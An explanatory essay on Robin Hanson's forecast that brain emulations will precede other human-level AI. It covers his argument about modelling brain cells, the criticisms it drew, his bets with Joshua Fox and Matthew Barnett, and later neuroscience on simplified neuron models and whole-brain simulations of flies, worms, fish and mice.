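# Robin Hanson's "Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?" and the forecast that brain emulation comes first

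## What Hanson argued in the post

*Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares two ways of building a machine as capable as a person. One is to copy a human brain into software, cell by cell. The other is to write or train software by any other means. Hanson expected the brain copy to come first.

Hanson's training is unusual for an economist. George Mason University's page *Robin D. Hanson* lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. The post is undated, but it probably dates from around March or April 2016, when Hanson was arguing the same points elsewhere.

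An "em", Hanson's short form for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain, built from a scan of that brain and models of its cells. He explained the idea to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it with moving a program from an old computer to a new one. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it. Writing an emulator requires a good understanding of the old hardware but none of the software. With an em, the brain's cells are the hardware, and whatever lets a person talk, plan or keep accounts is the software, which nobody has to understand.

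Three technologies have to be good enough before anyone can make an em. Each kind of brain cell needs a cell model, a program that takes the cell's input signals, updates an internal state and produces the cell's output signals. Brain scans need enough spatial and chemical resolution to show what is where. Computers need to be fast, cheap and highly parallel. Hanson told Horgan that none of these was ready, but that all three probably would be within roughly a century.

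In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumed that all this had succeeded and worked out the social consequences. He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the model of a scanned brain acts as the original person would in the same situation. With artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it can hold a job. Once these emulations, or ems, cost less than human workers, they displace people from almost all work. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive humans and would keep roughly the human range of desires. He presented this as one scenario among many, which deserved a book because its chance was at least one percent. In the post he goes further and takes a side on which technology is easier to reach.

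### The steps of the argument

Hanson uses "ordinary AI" to mean every route to human-level AI other than emulation. This includes both hand-written programs and deep learning, the training of large networks of simple units on data.

1. Both routes require people to understand something well enough to build a functional replacement for it, meaning a system that does the useful job of the original without copying how the original works inside.
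2. For ordinary AI, the thing to replace is a whole brain. Researchers have to find algorithms that can substitute for nearly everything useful that a brain does.
3. For ems, the thing to replace is a brain cell, and only the part of its work that matters to the brain: signals in, a change of state, signals out. Cells also reproduce and fight off attackers, and a cell model can leave all of that out.
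4. Ems need scans and computers as well, but the simpler brain cells are, the less detail the scan has to capture and the smaller the computer can be.
5. The relative difficulty of the two routes therefore depends mainly on whether people can model brain cells more simply than they can model brains.
6. They probably can, so ems are the easier route and should come first.

The bet that closes the post is only about simplicity, but Hanson treats whatever is simpler as what will arrive sooner. For instance, he describes his opponents as expecting researchers to find substitutes for brains more quickly than substitutes for brain cells.

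The argument depends heavily on the word "understand" in step 1. A finished em would be enormously complicated because it would contain a record of every cell and connection in someone's brain, but a scanner would supply that record, and no person would have to make sense of it. "Model complexity" in this argument therefore has to mean how much people must work out for themselves. If it also included whatever a machine measures, an em would be about the most complex program anyone had ever proposed, and the comparison would be reversed.

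Step 4 is only partly right. Simple cells reduce what a scanner must record about each cell, but not the number of cells or connections, and an em needs them all. Two commenters on Overcoming Bias argued over a related difficulty. One said that a physical scan of a hard drive would not help anyone copy its contents unless they knew how the drive encodes them. The other replied that a fine enough scan captures both the encoding and the decoding machinery, but conceded that the less people know about brains, the more detail the scan must capture by brute force. That concession fits Hanson's step, since it implies that scanning is harder when people understand cells less well. It also means that poor cell models would make the modelling, scanning and computing for ems all harder.

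### The question in the title

Hanson grants that a brain cannot be simpler than the cells it is made of. He asks whether the best *substitute* for a brain could be simpler than the best substitute for a brain cell, and he accepts that it could.

A little notation makes the point easier to check. Let *C* be the complexity of a brain cell and *B* that of a brain. Let *c* be the complexity of the simplest model that can do a cell's job, and *b* that of the simplest program, ems aside, that can do a brain's job. A substitute never has to be more complex than the original, so *c* is at most *C*. People who expect ordinary AI first are then committed to

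*b* < *c* ≤ *C* ≤ *B*

and nothing in that line is contradictory. Hanson says that it requires two things. Brains must be far more complex than the best programs that can replace them, and brain cells must not be far more complex than the best models of them. His second condition is stricter than the arithmetic demands. If a cell model were a hundredth as complex as a cell, and the substitute for a brain were simpler still, ordinary AI would win anyway. What counts is which of the two simplifications goes further.

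Hanson plainly thought it strange to believe both that engineers were close to a design for intelligence far simpler than the evolved one, and that the evolved one depended on intricate cells that no model could simplify. Natural selection would have favoured brains that needed fewer resources, so both beliefs could hold only if simplifying the brains or the cells had lost the intelligence each time. But Hanson's own wording suggests an answer, because he writes that evolution was looking for variations on the first design it found that worked. Such a search can miss a much simpler design that is very different from the first, so its failure is weak evidence that no such design exists.

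Hanson thought so many people expected ordinary AI first largely because of excitement. He noted that bursts of enthusiasm about AI had come every decade or two, and that the median published forecast had long put human-level AI thirty years away. The median AI researcher in surveys said forty years, although the same researchers reported that their own subfields had progressed five to ten times more slowly than that forecast implied over the previous twenty years. Cell modelling had attracted less excitement. Few neuroscientists publicly predicted ems soon, and nobody had surveyed them. Hanson thought this difference in hype had no bearing on which problem is harder. But his argument doesn't account for the money and people that hype brings, and a harder problem with a thousand times the workforce may well be solved first.

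### Why he bet on the cells

Hanson thinks there is a good chance that most brain cells do something simple for the brain, and he gives two reasons. First, in the parts of the brain that people have managed to emulate, such as those that first process sight and sound, what the cells do for the brain "really does seem pretty simple". Second, most cells in most organs do something simple for the body, however complex their chemistry is.

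Artificial ears are the everyday example. In a healthy inner ear, thousands of hair cells turn vibration into nerve signals, and cells at different places along a coiled tube respond to different pitches. A cochlear implant instead uses a microphone, a small processor that splits sound into frequency bands, and a row of one or two dozen electrodes inside the tube. Each electrode stimulates nearby nerve fibres according to how loud its band is. Many deaf people can follow speech with the implant, even though it contains nothing like a hair cell.

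Hanson had already drawn a general rule from such devices in January 2011, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, also on Overcoming Bias, where he noted that 200,000 people had artificial ears. He wrote that emulating a biological signal processor requires only its key internal signals and the way each part maps inputs to outputs. These are typically a tiny fraction of the physical activity inside it, because a signal processor generally has to keep its signals separate from the other physical events around them. He allowed a rare exception for systems that put random inputs to use. Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, doubted that the rule carries over to brains. He argued that computers may be easy to emulate because engineers design them, whereas the brain evolved, with no guarantee that its signals are so neatly separated.

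The ear example also supports Hanson's argument less than he wanted. Engineers worked out what the ear as a whole does for the brain and built a device that does it, rather than building an ear out of artificial hair cells. In the post's terms, that is the ordinary-AI route, and for the ear it was the shorter one. Hanson's answer is that an ear has one main job, while a brain has many.

The other half of Hanson's case, and probably the more important one, is that it may take a complex system to do everything humans do, even if a simple system can do each task. He said most people use "intelligence" to mean something like being mentally better, and he saw no reason why being better should be simple. Humans do a very wide range of tasks, and the artificial systems he knew of did only a small part of them. He also thought that language, laughter, friendship, law and markets were mostly functional,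 and that any large advanced society would need something like them. Many people who expected fast progress in AI supposed instead that machines would discard them as useless.

Hanson gave more detail in an interview that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He said that the brain appears to consist of many modules with differing structures, and that a single mental task may involve several of them. The more modules there are, the less an improvement to any one of them helps the whole. Complex systems such as economies, ecologies and large programs usually improve through many small changes to details. Open Philanthropy's staff thought it more plausible that a few insights might let an AI *learn* quickly in many areas than that a few insights would directly raise performance everywhere. A small set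 of learning algorithms could then produce a very complicated system. This possibility bears on the weak point of steps 1 and 2. Hanson assumes that a scanner can supply the detail of an em without people having to understand it. If training can do the same for an ordinary AI, the breadth of human ability no longer shows that people must understand a great deal to match it.

Hanson also treats exceptions unevenly. He says that large parts of the brain may be simple but the rest can still be vastly complex, so ordinary AI has to wait for the hard parts. He claims only that *most* cells do something simple, yet he told Horgan that an em needs models of all the kinds of cell in a brain. A few difficult cell types that are essential to the mind would delay ems just as a few difficult brain regions would delay ordinary AI.

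### Wheels, calculators and toy neurons

The most common complaint from readers was that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. "Which is simpler, a leg or a wheel?" one asked on Overcoming Bias, pointing out that internal combustion engines came long before usable robotic legs. One reply was that legs had been vastly more useful than wheels until recently. A longer reply observed that a wheel can do without most of what a leg has because factories make new wheels, mechanics change worn ones, and people lay flat roads. Without that support, wheels cannot compete with legs that grow and mend themselves. This explains well why wheels are simple, but it gives little support to Hanson's forecast, because people did build the roads. If people can likewise arrange surroundings that support ordinary AI, its makers have less of the brain to replace.

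Hanson had met a more general version of the objection years before, on a mailing list in November 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and at the time his co-blogger, asked whether anyone in the history of technology had ever *first* reproduced a desirable effect by emulating biology at a lower level, without understanding what produced the effect. Yudkowsky noted that cars do not emulate the biochemistry of horses, nor sonar that of bats. Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, answered that he knew of no important cases and that the lack of them "should give us pause". But he thought the comparison unfair, because a car reproduces none of a horse's computation, while the computation is exactly what a brain emulation is meant to reproduce. People routinely copy computation without understanding it when they port software or record music. Probably no one had ever really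 wanted to reproduce the behaviour of complex *biological* software before, so the historical record is weak evidence either way. The software cases are also limited as evidence, because people who port a program have an exact specification of the old machine, and nobody has one for a neuron.

One reader wrote that people got computers to do arithmetic without finding out how brains do it, very likely with simpler algorithms than the brain's, and that general intelligence might be similar. The reply cited AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal problem-solver that fits in a few lines of notation but is far too complex for any computer to run. This rules out AIXI but doesn't show that every simple, general method must fail in the same way. Hanson could accept the calculator example anyway, since he allowed that each single task might have a simple solution. Another reader noted that automation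 had so far replaced people one task at a time, and expected this to continue, bypassing anything like an em. This is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because if narrow systems can together take over the jobs, nobody needs one complex system that does everything.

One commenter, who had spent a few semesters in a lab that simulated neural networks, reported that people there found networks easier to model than single neurons. They could describe a network with something like Hebb's 1949 theory that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, whereas modeling a realistic neuron meant dealing with electrochemistry, neurotransmitter levels and a wide variety of cell types. The networks they modeled were made of very crude neurons, so this does not necessarily contradict Hanson's claim. If crude neurons were enough to run a scanned brain, Hanson would be right about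 cells and ems would be easier to build. If they were enough only to do useful work in a network that engineers designed themselves, the result would be ordinary AI. Another commenter argued that simplification helps ordinary AI, because a person's brain depends on how real neurons behave and an upload may not run on simplified ones. Builders of ordinary AI can use any shortcut that works, while those building an em are limited to shortcuts that leave the person intact.

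Rafal Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, a contribution to the Extropy mailing list, disputed the inference that brain emulation will come sooner because brain cells are simpler than brains. He had spent several years on a failed search for genes that help to wire one part of the brain. Altering a mouse and reading out the effects took between six months and a couple of years and needed a university laboratory, he wrote, while altering a program and seeing the first results could take five minutes and a workstation. He put the difference in time and cost at about four orders of magnitude. Because people who study cells learn so much more slowly, he expected general AI long before anybody uploaded a mouse. He agreed with Hanson that some old, deep parts of the brain are intricate and hard to decipher, but thought a designer of AI could ignore them, because what people call intelligence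 resides mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Hanson asked what evidence there was that a good model of the cortex would be enough for most jobs. Smigrodzki conceded that walking, manual dexterity and simple emotions need much more than the cortex, but held that it would suffice for all "intelligent, non-automatic actions".

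## What would count as the forecast being right

There is no agreed way to measure how simple a model of a cell or a mind is, so Hanson's guess about which is simpler is hard to check directly. It is easier to check the forecast he drew from it, that ems will reach human-level ability and economic dominance before ordinary AI does, but either condition could be met without the other. An em that ran at a thousandth of human speed on the world's largest computer would have human-level ability and almost no economic effect. An ordinary AI could do nine tenths of all paid work and still fail at a few things that any adult can do. Hanson accepted terms for settling the matter in two bets, one with Joshua Fox and one with Matthew Barnett.

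### The bet with Joshua Fox

In an undated post on his blog, Hanson announced a bet with Fox, a writer on AI risk, about whether brain emulations (ems) or other artificial general intelligence (AGI) will dominate first. The bet comes due when non-biological intelligence that is general and at least human-level first routinely controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. Computing power is measured in gate operations per second, the rate at which a chip's elementary logic circuits switch, and human brains count as performing some equivalent number. Hanson wins if ems control more of the machines' share at that moment, and Fox wins if other AGI does. The loser pays what $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet is worth by then.

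The odds are even, so Hanson presumably thought ems were at least as likely as not to win, if any kind of AGI does. The bet has no deadline, and if no kind of AGI ever wins, nobody pays. Hanson also asked readers to name the odds and amounts at which they would take either side, because one bet between two people is much less informative than a market price.

A later addition to the bet's terms covers hybrids. The judge must decide which end of a spectrum is closer to what happened. One end is an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain, and the other is general algorithms of the kind that typically appeared in AI journals when the two made the bet. An emulation that its owners had trimmed and sped up would still fall near the first end, while a large network that learned from data would fall near the second, even if its designers had borrowed a few ideas from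 neuroscience.

The bet is void if its terms make little sense when the time comes. Hanson and Fox said this could happen if it is too hard to tell whether a machine's intelligence is general, human-level or emulation-based, which devices contain computing power, or which devices control which others. They agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity. One reader objected that such a bet depends entirely on each side trusting the other to apply the criteria honestly, and that people from opposed ideological camps wouldn't have that trust.

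Hanson's stated reason for the bet differs from the argument about cells. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated many details that fit the details of things around them, and the more they accumulate, the less sense it makes to redesign them from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to it. He therefore expected new minds that can inherit most of that detail to have a strong competitive advantage.

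This reason applies to any machine that inherits a lot from human minds, by whatever means, but the added clause covers only machines that resemble a copy of someone's cell connections. If ordinary AI picked up much of the same detail from human writing, Hanson could be right about inheritance and still owe Fox the money.

### How far away the computing trigger is

The terms don't specify the computing power of a brain, and the date of settlement depends heavily on that number. This rough calculation assumes 8 billion people and 30 million AI chips worldwide, each performing 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, about what a leading chip of 2022 could do. Together the chips perform 3 × 10^22 operations per second. The table compares that total with the computing power of human brains under three assumptions.

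| Assumed operations per second per brain | All human brains together | AI chips as a share of the human total | Years for the chips to catch up, if their total doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 38% | about 1.5 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 0.4% | about 8 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 0.004% | about 15 |

At 10^12 operations per brain, the chips would already be ahead. The chip count is a guess, but a threefold error in it moves each date by only about a year and a half, while each step down the table adds more than six years. The bet's use of gate operations as its unit adds to the uncertainty, because a single multiplication on a chip takes hundreds or thousands of them and there is no standard way to convert a neuron's activity into gates.

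These figures also don't account for who controls the hardware. People control phones, laptops and data centres as well as their own brains, so that hardware belongs on the human side until a human-level AI takes charge of it. A chip that runs a chatbot at someone's request could go in either column, and the choice changes both totals. A judge who puts such chips in the human column might wait decades longer than the table suggests.

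The number of operations we assume a brain performs affects when the bet comes due more directly than it affects who wins. If the number is high, the bet comes due later and ems have more time to arrive. But if an em needs about as many operations as the brain it copies, a high number also makes ems expensive. At 10^17 operations, one em working at human speed would need a hundred of these chips, whereas at 10^13 a single chip could run a hundred ems.

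### The bet with Matthew Barnett

Hanson and Barnett, a researcher on AI progress, have a bet that comes due when official statistics show labour-force participation in the United States below 10 percent. Hanson wins if em-like AI is then adding more to gross domestic product (GDP) than other AI, and Barnett wins if it is adding less.

The participation rate is the share of civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons, who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62 percent in 2025. The lowest rate on record is 58.1 percent, according to *A Bet Not Taken (But My Offer Of It Remains Open!)* (2025), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek. The blog's writer had offered in 2017 to bet $10,000 that no annual rate in the next 20 years would fall below that. For the rate to fall from 62 to 10 percent, about five in six people now in the labour force would have to leave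 it. People who lose their jobs but keep looking for work still count as participating.

Few forecasters expect a large fall in labour force participation soon. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public how AI would affect the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only small declines in participation, in line with population ageing. So the Barnett bet probably has years to run even if AI improves quickly.

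The participation rate is much easier to look up than the world's computing power, but the second half of the test is harder to measure. National accounts don't break down GDP by the kind of software that helped produce it. If ems designed a drug, ordinary AI ran the trials and robots made the pills, somebody would have to decide how much of the drug's value to attribute to each. That decision would matter little if one kind of AI were far ahead of the other.

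Because the trigger comes so late, Hanson can also win the bet when his forecast about order is wrong, or lose it when the forecast is right. Suppose ordinary AI matches people at every mental task in 2030, ems follow in 2040, and participation drops below 10 percent in 2050, by which time ems are earning more. Hanson would win although ems came second. If ems came first but remained too costly for most work, and ordinary AI then overtook them, he would lose. The same is true of the Fox bet, which also depends on shares on the day of the trigger. Both bets test economic dominance, so which technology first reaches human-level ability has to be judged separately.

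In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked other forecasters about the bet on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities. As of October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance, far below the even odds he accepted from Fox. By November 2025, 89 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI. In will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 76 forecasters also gave 1 percent. These two questions use their own definitions, and an upload need not be cheap enough to take anyone's job, so their results are not an update of the 3 percent. They do suggest that these forecasters expect ordinary AI to lead by more than a narrow margin.

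### The claim that the book will prove a useful guide

Hanson has made another prediction that sounds like ems-first but is considerably weaker. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he gave his book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future, without assuming anything about which AI comes first. The post probably dates from 2019, three years after the book, because a reader asked what had happened "in the last three years" to raise the figure from 5 percent.

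In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 5 percent without that condition. His later figure of 80 percent is the chance that the analysis is useful at all during some period. Part of the increase comes from the change in what he was estimating, though he also said he had become much more confident.

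Hanson worded the new claim as a bet. Within X doublings of the world economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, more than Y percent of world income will, for a period, be spent on em work, and the book will be a useful guide to that period. He left X and Y open but wrote that the book would stay relevant even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income.

This claim covers the period that starts when cheap ems appear, so Hanson could still be right even if ordinary AI reached human level first, took over most jobs and kept most of the income. His post describes computers taking a growing share of mental work from people before ems arrive, and ems then taking many of those jobs back.

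Hanson based his argument that ems would win back work humans had lost on how new technologies replace old ones. Some replace them almost completely, as asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads, while others leave many uses for the old technology. People still walk, wear wool and build with wood. An old technology lasts longer when the jobs are varied and the new technology's advantage differs a lot from one job to another. Mental work is among the most varied kinds of work, so Hanson expected brains to stay competitive at many tasks for a long time.

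The main threat to human minds is that they are stuck in biological hardware that hardly improves, while computers keep getting better. This could let machines beat people even at tasks where the brain has the better software. Brain emulations would not have this disadvantage, because they would run on the same computers as ordinary AI. Hanson also argued that brain software is "a marvel of integration and abstraction", whereas artificial software relies more on separate modules. Modules make programs smaller and quicker to build, but the programs also decay faster as people change them. He concluded that, for a long time, matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments.

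Hanson thought ordinary AI could displace ems if one team found a few key insights and quickly built a system better than everything else at almost all mental tasks, but he called this scenario "pretty crazy". A reader replied that the real competition for ems is steady progress in machine intelligence, which needs no sudden breakthrough, and that simulated brains would "arrive late to the party" and have little economic importance. This objection directly challenges the 80 percent forecast, because gradual improvement can also end with ordinary AI doing every job more cheaply. To answer it, Hanson has to argue that artificial software will remain worse than ems at some large class of tasks. The economics of roads and wool cannot settle that, because it depends on how AI develops.

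The forecast's wording would also be hard to apply if ordinary AI came long enough before ems. Its time period starts when an em costs no more than the median human worker, but if hardly anyone still works for pay, that wage may be tiny or may not exist.

Readers tried to turn the claim into a wager. One offered to bet that the wages of ems, defined as uploads of specific people who keep their memories and personalities, would always remain below 10 percent of GDP. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied by suggesting a deadline of fewer than ten economic doublings after ems match human wages. The length of that period depends on how fast the economy grows. Liron Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, described Hanson as expecting some future change to cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months. Ten doublings take 150 years at the first rate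 and 20 months at the second. The reader who offered the bet, and who expected much of the growth to come before ems, proposed ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter.

The discussion also covered whether ems would resemble the people in the book. One reader expected employers to strip out love, hate and other desires, and to link em brains so closely that they would no longer be separate individuals. Ems could then earn a large share of world income in a society the book does not describe. The reply was that people also use feelings such as love in their dealings with firms and colleagues, so removing them would damage the worker. That reply is fairly strong if Hanson is right that brain software is highly integrated.

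### What Hanson has said since 2024

Hanson discussed whether ems would come first again in Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, which probably dates from 2026, since he describes *The Age of Em* as a book from ten years ago. He said that an em is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", but that it wasn't crazy to think ems would be the first to reach human level, and he still saw "a substantial chance" of it. He had also come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future in the book "will be put off for longer than I had hoped".

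Claiming only a substantial chance is more cautious than the post or the Fox bet. A substantial chance could be 20 percent or 60, while someone who accepts even odds should put the chance at 50 percent or higher. The delay alone doesn't change the expected order, because Hanson has long expected ordinary AI to be slow too. Shapira reported him saying in 2024 that AGI could take a hundred years.

His other recent writing adds little on the question. In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, he called the AIs that people are now making from human texts "our descendants", without mentioning ems. When a reader wrote that he seemed to have changed his mind about AGI, which he had once thought decades if not centuries away, the reply, apparently from Hanson, was "I said nothing about timescales here." Of the dozen posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026, most were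 about morality and cultural change, and none had ems in its title. He still gives talks on the book, including *The Age of EM* (Hanson 2026) at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. He has not withdrawn the ems-first forecast in any of these, but he now claims no more for it than "a substantial chance".

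## How simply brain cells can be modelled

Hanson's evidence that a small program can do a brain cell's job came mainly from artificial ears and from the parts of the brain that first process sight and sound. Neuroscientists have since measured how small a program can be and still behave like a neuron in the cortex, and have modelled entire small brains using very simple simulated cells.

### Copying a single neuron

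A neuron in the cortex receives signals from other neurons at thousands of contact points called synapses, most of them on branching fibres called dendrites. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the cell's voltage. When the voltage at the cell body gets high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. The simplest common model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over tens of milliseconds and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The most detailed models divide the cell into hundreds of compartments and solve equations for the electrical channels in each.

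Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, compared these two kinds of model. They fed random trains of input spikes to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex and logged its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. Then they trained artificial neural networks of various sizes to predict the output from the input. A network with a single hidden unit could reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the layer 5 neuron required seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the brain research centre where the three work, says one real neuron requires 600 to 900 simple artificial units.

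Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the dendrite around them is already active, so neighbouring synapses can reinforce each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units matched the cell about as well.

The large network was accurate. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, it gave the higher probability of firing to the right one 99.1 percent of the time. But its spike predictions were less accurate than that score suggests. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each spike, so false alarms in only 0.2 percent of them would add about two wrong spikes every second.

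If every neuron needed its own deep network, Hanson's claim would be in trouble. Beniaguev and colleagues warned, however, that the size of their network was only an upper bound, because a better design might do the same job with less. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. Their model, the ELM neuron, works in four steps:

1. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades with time.
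2. A small network combines all the traces with the current contents of some memory units.
3. The result updates the memory units, each of which decays at its own rate.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike.

The ELM neuron matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with about 50,000 trainable numbers, against about 10 million for the earlier network. A variant that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as if they sat on one branch of a dendrite, needed 8,104, and one version needed only 5,329. The known upper limit on *c*, the complexity of the simplest adequate cell model in Hanson's argument, thus fell more than a thousandfold in about three years. The cell is still more complex than an integrate-and-fire unit. Accurate versions of the ELM neuron needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than standard simplified models have, and they became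 much less accurate when Spieler and colleagues simplified the way inputs combine.

Hanson's argument depends on what people have to understand, and by that measure the result is even better, because people wrote a few lines of equations and training found their parameters. The result is also slightly awkward for him, because it used deep learning to simplify the cell, and he counts deep learning as part of the rival route.

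Both groups copied a simulation rather than a living cell, so any mistake in the simulation is also in the copy. The simulated cell's synapses have fixed strengths, so it doesn't learn. It also has no neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Both groups studied only one cell type, from a rat. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, artificial networks of every depth tested copied a simulated human neuron less accurately than a comparable rat one.

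### Whole brains made of simple cells

A cell model could get many individual spikes wrong and still be good enough to run a brain. The best test so far is in the fruit fly. An adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 researchers published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the models that followed. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, led the work on a prominent one.

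Shiu's group simulated more than 127,000 neurons and gave all of them the same integrate-and-fire model. They took the number of synapses between each pair of cells from the connectome, and used predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits the cells it connects to. They fitted only one number, the strength assigned to each synapse throughout the brain. They chose a value at which strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

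Of 164 predictions from the model, 91 percent were right when compared with experiments on real flies. The predictions covered which neurons respond to a taste and which ones a fly needs in order to feed or groom its antennae. Researchers also learned from the model that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. These results are probably the strongest evidence for Hanson's claim, because the model's cells are about as crude as cells can be and nearly all the information is in the wiring.

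But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Shiu's group left out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and treated dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory. Real flies fight more after a period alone. They also remember being rejected by a mate, a memory that a model with fixed synapses cannot form.

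Lappalainen and colleagues used training to fill in missing cell properties. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system from its wiring, then adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion. The model's neurons developed direction preferences known from real flies, but only when the wiring and the signs of the synapses were correct. Training can apparently replace some of the measurements otherwise needed to build an em, at least where researchers know what a circuit is for.

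The roundworm *C. elegans* is a much less encouraging case. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, yet nobody has produced an emulation that the field accepts. Part of the trouble is that the field has no standard test for one. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe several gaps in the data:

- Most of the worm's neurons appear to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them.
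- The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells with no synapse in common. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one by one and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often failed to follow the wiring diagram.
- Large recordings capture about half of the neurons, partly because the worm's head bends and squashes as it moves.
- Between 40 and 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ from one worm to the next, and the 1986 map combined several animals.

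The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of electrical channel, inside a virtual body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm can crawl in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, still calls it the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, but notes that it cannot learn and is not a copy of any particular worm.

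The worm shows that a wiring diagram and simple cell models are not always enough. It is weaker evidence about humans, because human neurons, unlike the worm's, communicate mainly by spikes. A worm may also depend more on the quirks of individual cells, since it often has only one or two neurons for a job. Much cruder cell models have done better in the fly, which has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm.

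Work on fish fits the same pattern. Vishwanathan and colleagues took the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of one larval zebrafish and modelled them with the simplest possible cells, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. The model reproduced how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Nobody has done this for the whole brain of about 100,000 neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 of them in one fish for two hours, about once a second. Networks trained on the recording could predict the next few moments of activity but did poorly further ahead. As of September 2025, the connectome of that fish was a year or so from release. It should allow a much better test, because the wiring and activity will come from the same animal.

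The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and models cover only pieces of it. The largest densely mapped block is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The most accurate recent predictions of neural activity used no wiring data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos. The network is a functional replacement for a piece of brain, built without models of cells. By the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the brain's outputs without reproducing their internal causes.

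### What simple cells save

Hanson argued that simpler cells would also make scanning and computing easier. They would make scanning only modestly easier, because a scanner has to resolve features of about 15 nanometres to see individual synapses, however the cells are modelled. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, describing a human brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits each, or roughly 2 petabytes in all. The neurons' own settings, at 1,000 bits per neuron, add less than one percent.

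Simpler cell models would save more on measuring chemistry. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal very little about which receptors a synapse has. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see fine detail, can also label about four to six specific proteins in each round of imaging. If a cell model needs twenty proteins instead of five, the imaging may cost around four times as much.

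Scanning has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is proofreading, in which people correct the errors software makes when it traces cells through the images. The fly connectome team cut this to 19 minutes per neuron, but it took more than three and a half hours per neuron in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that pace, a human brain would need about 300 billion hours of work. Newer software makes many fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it has cut the cost of proofreading small blocks of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging them.

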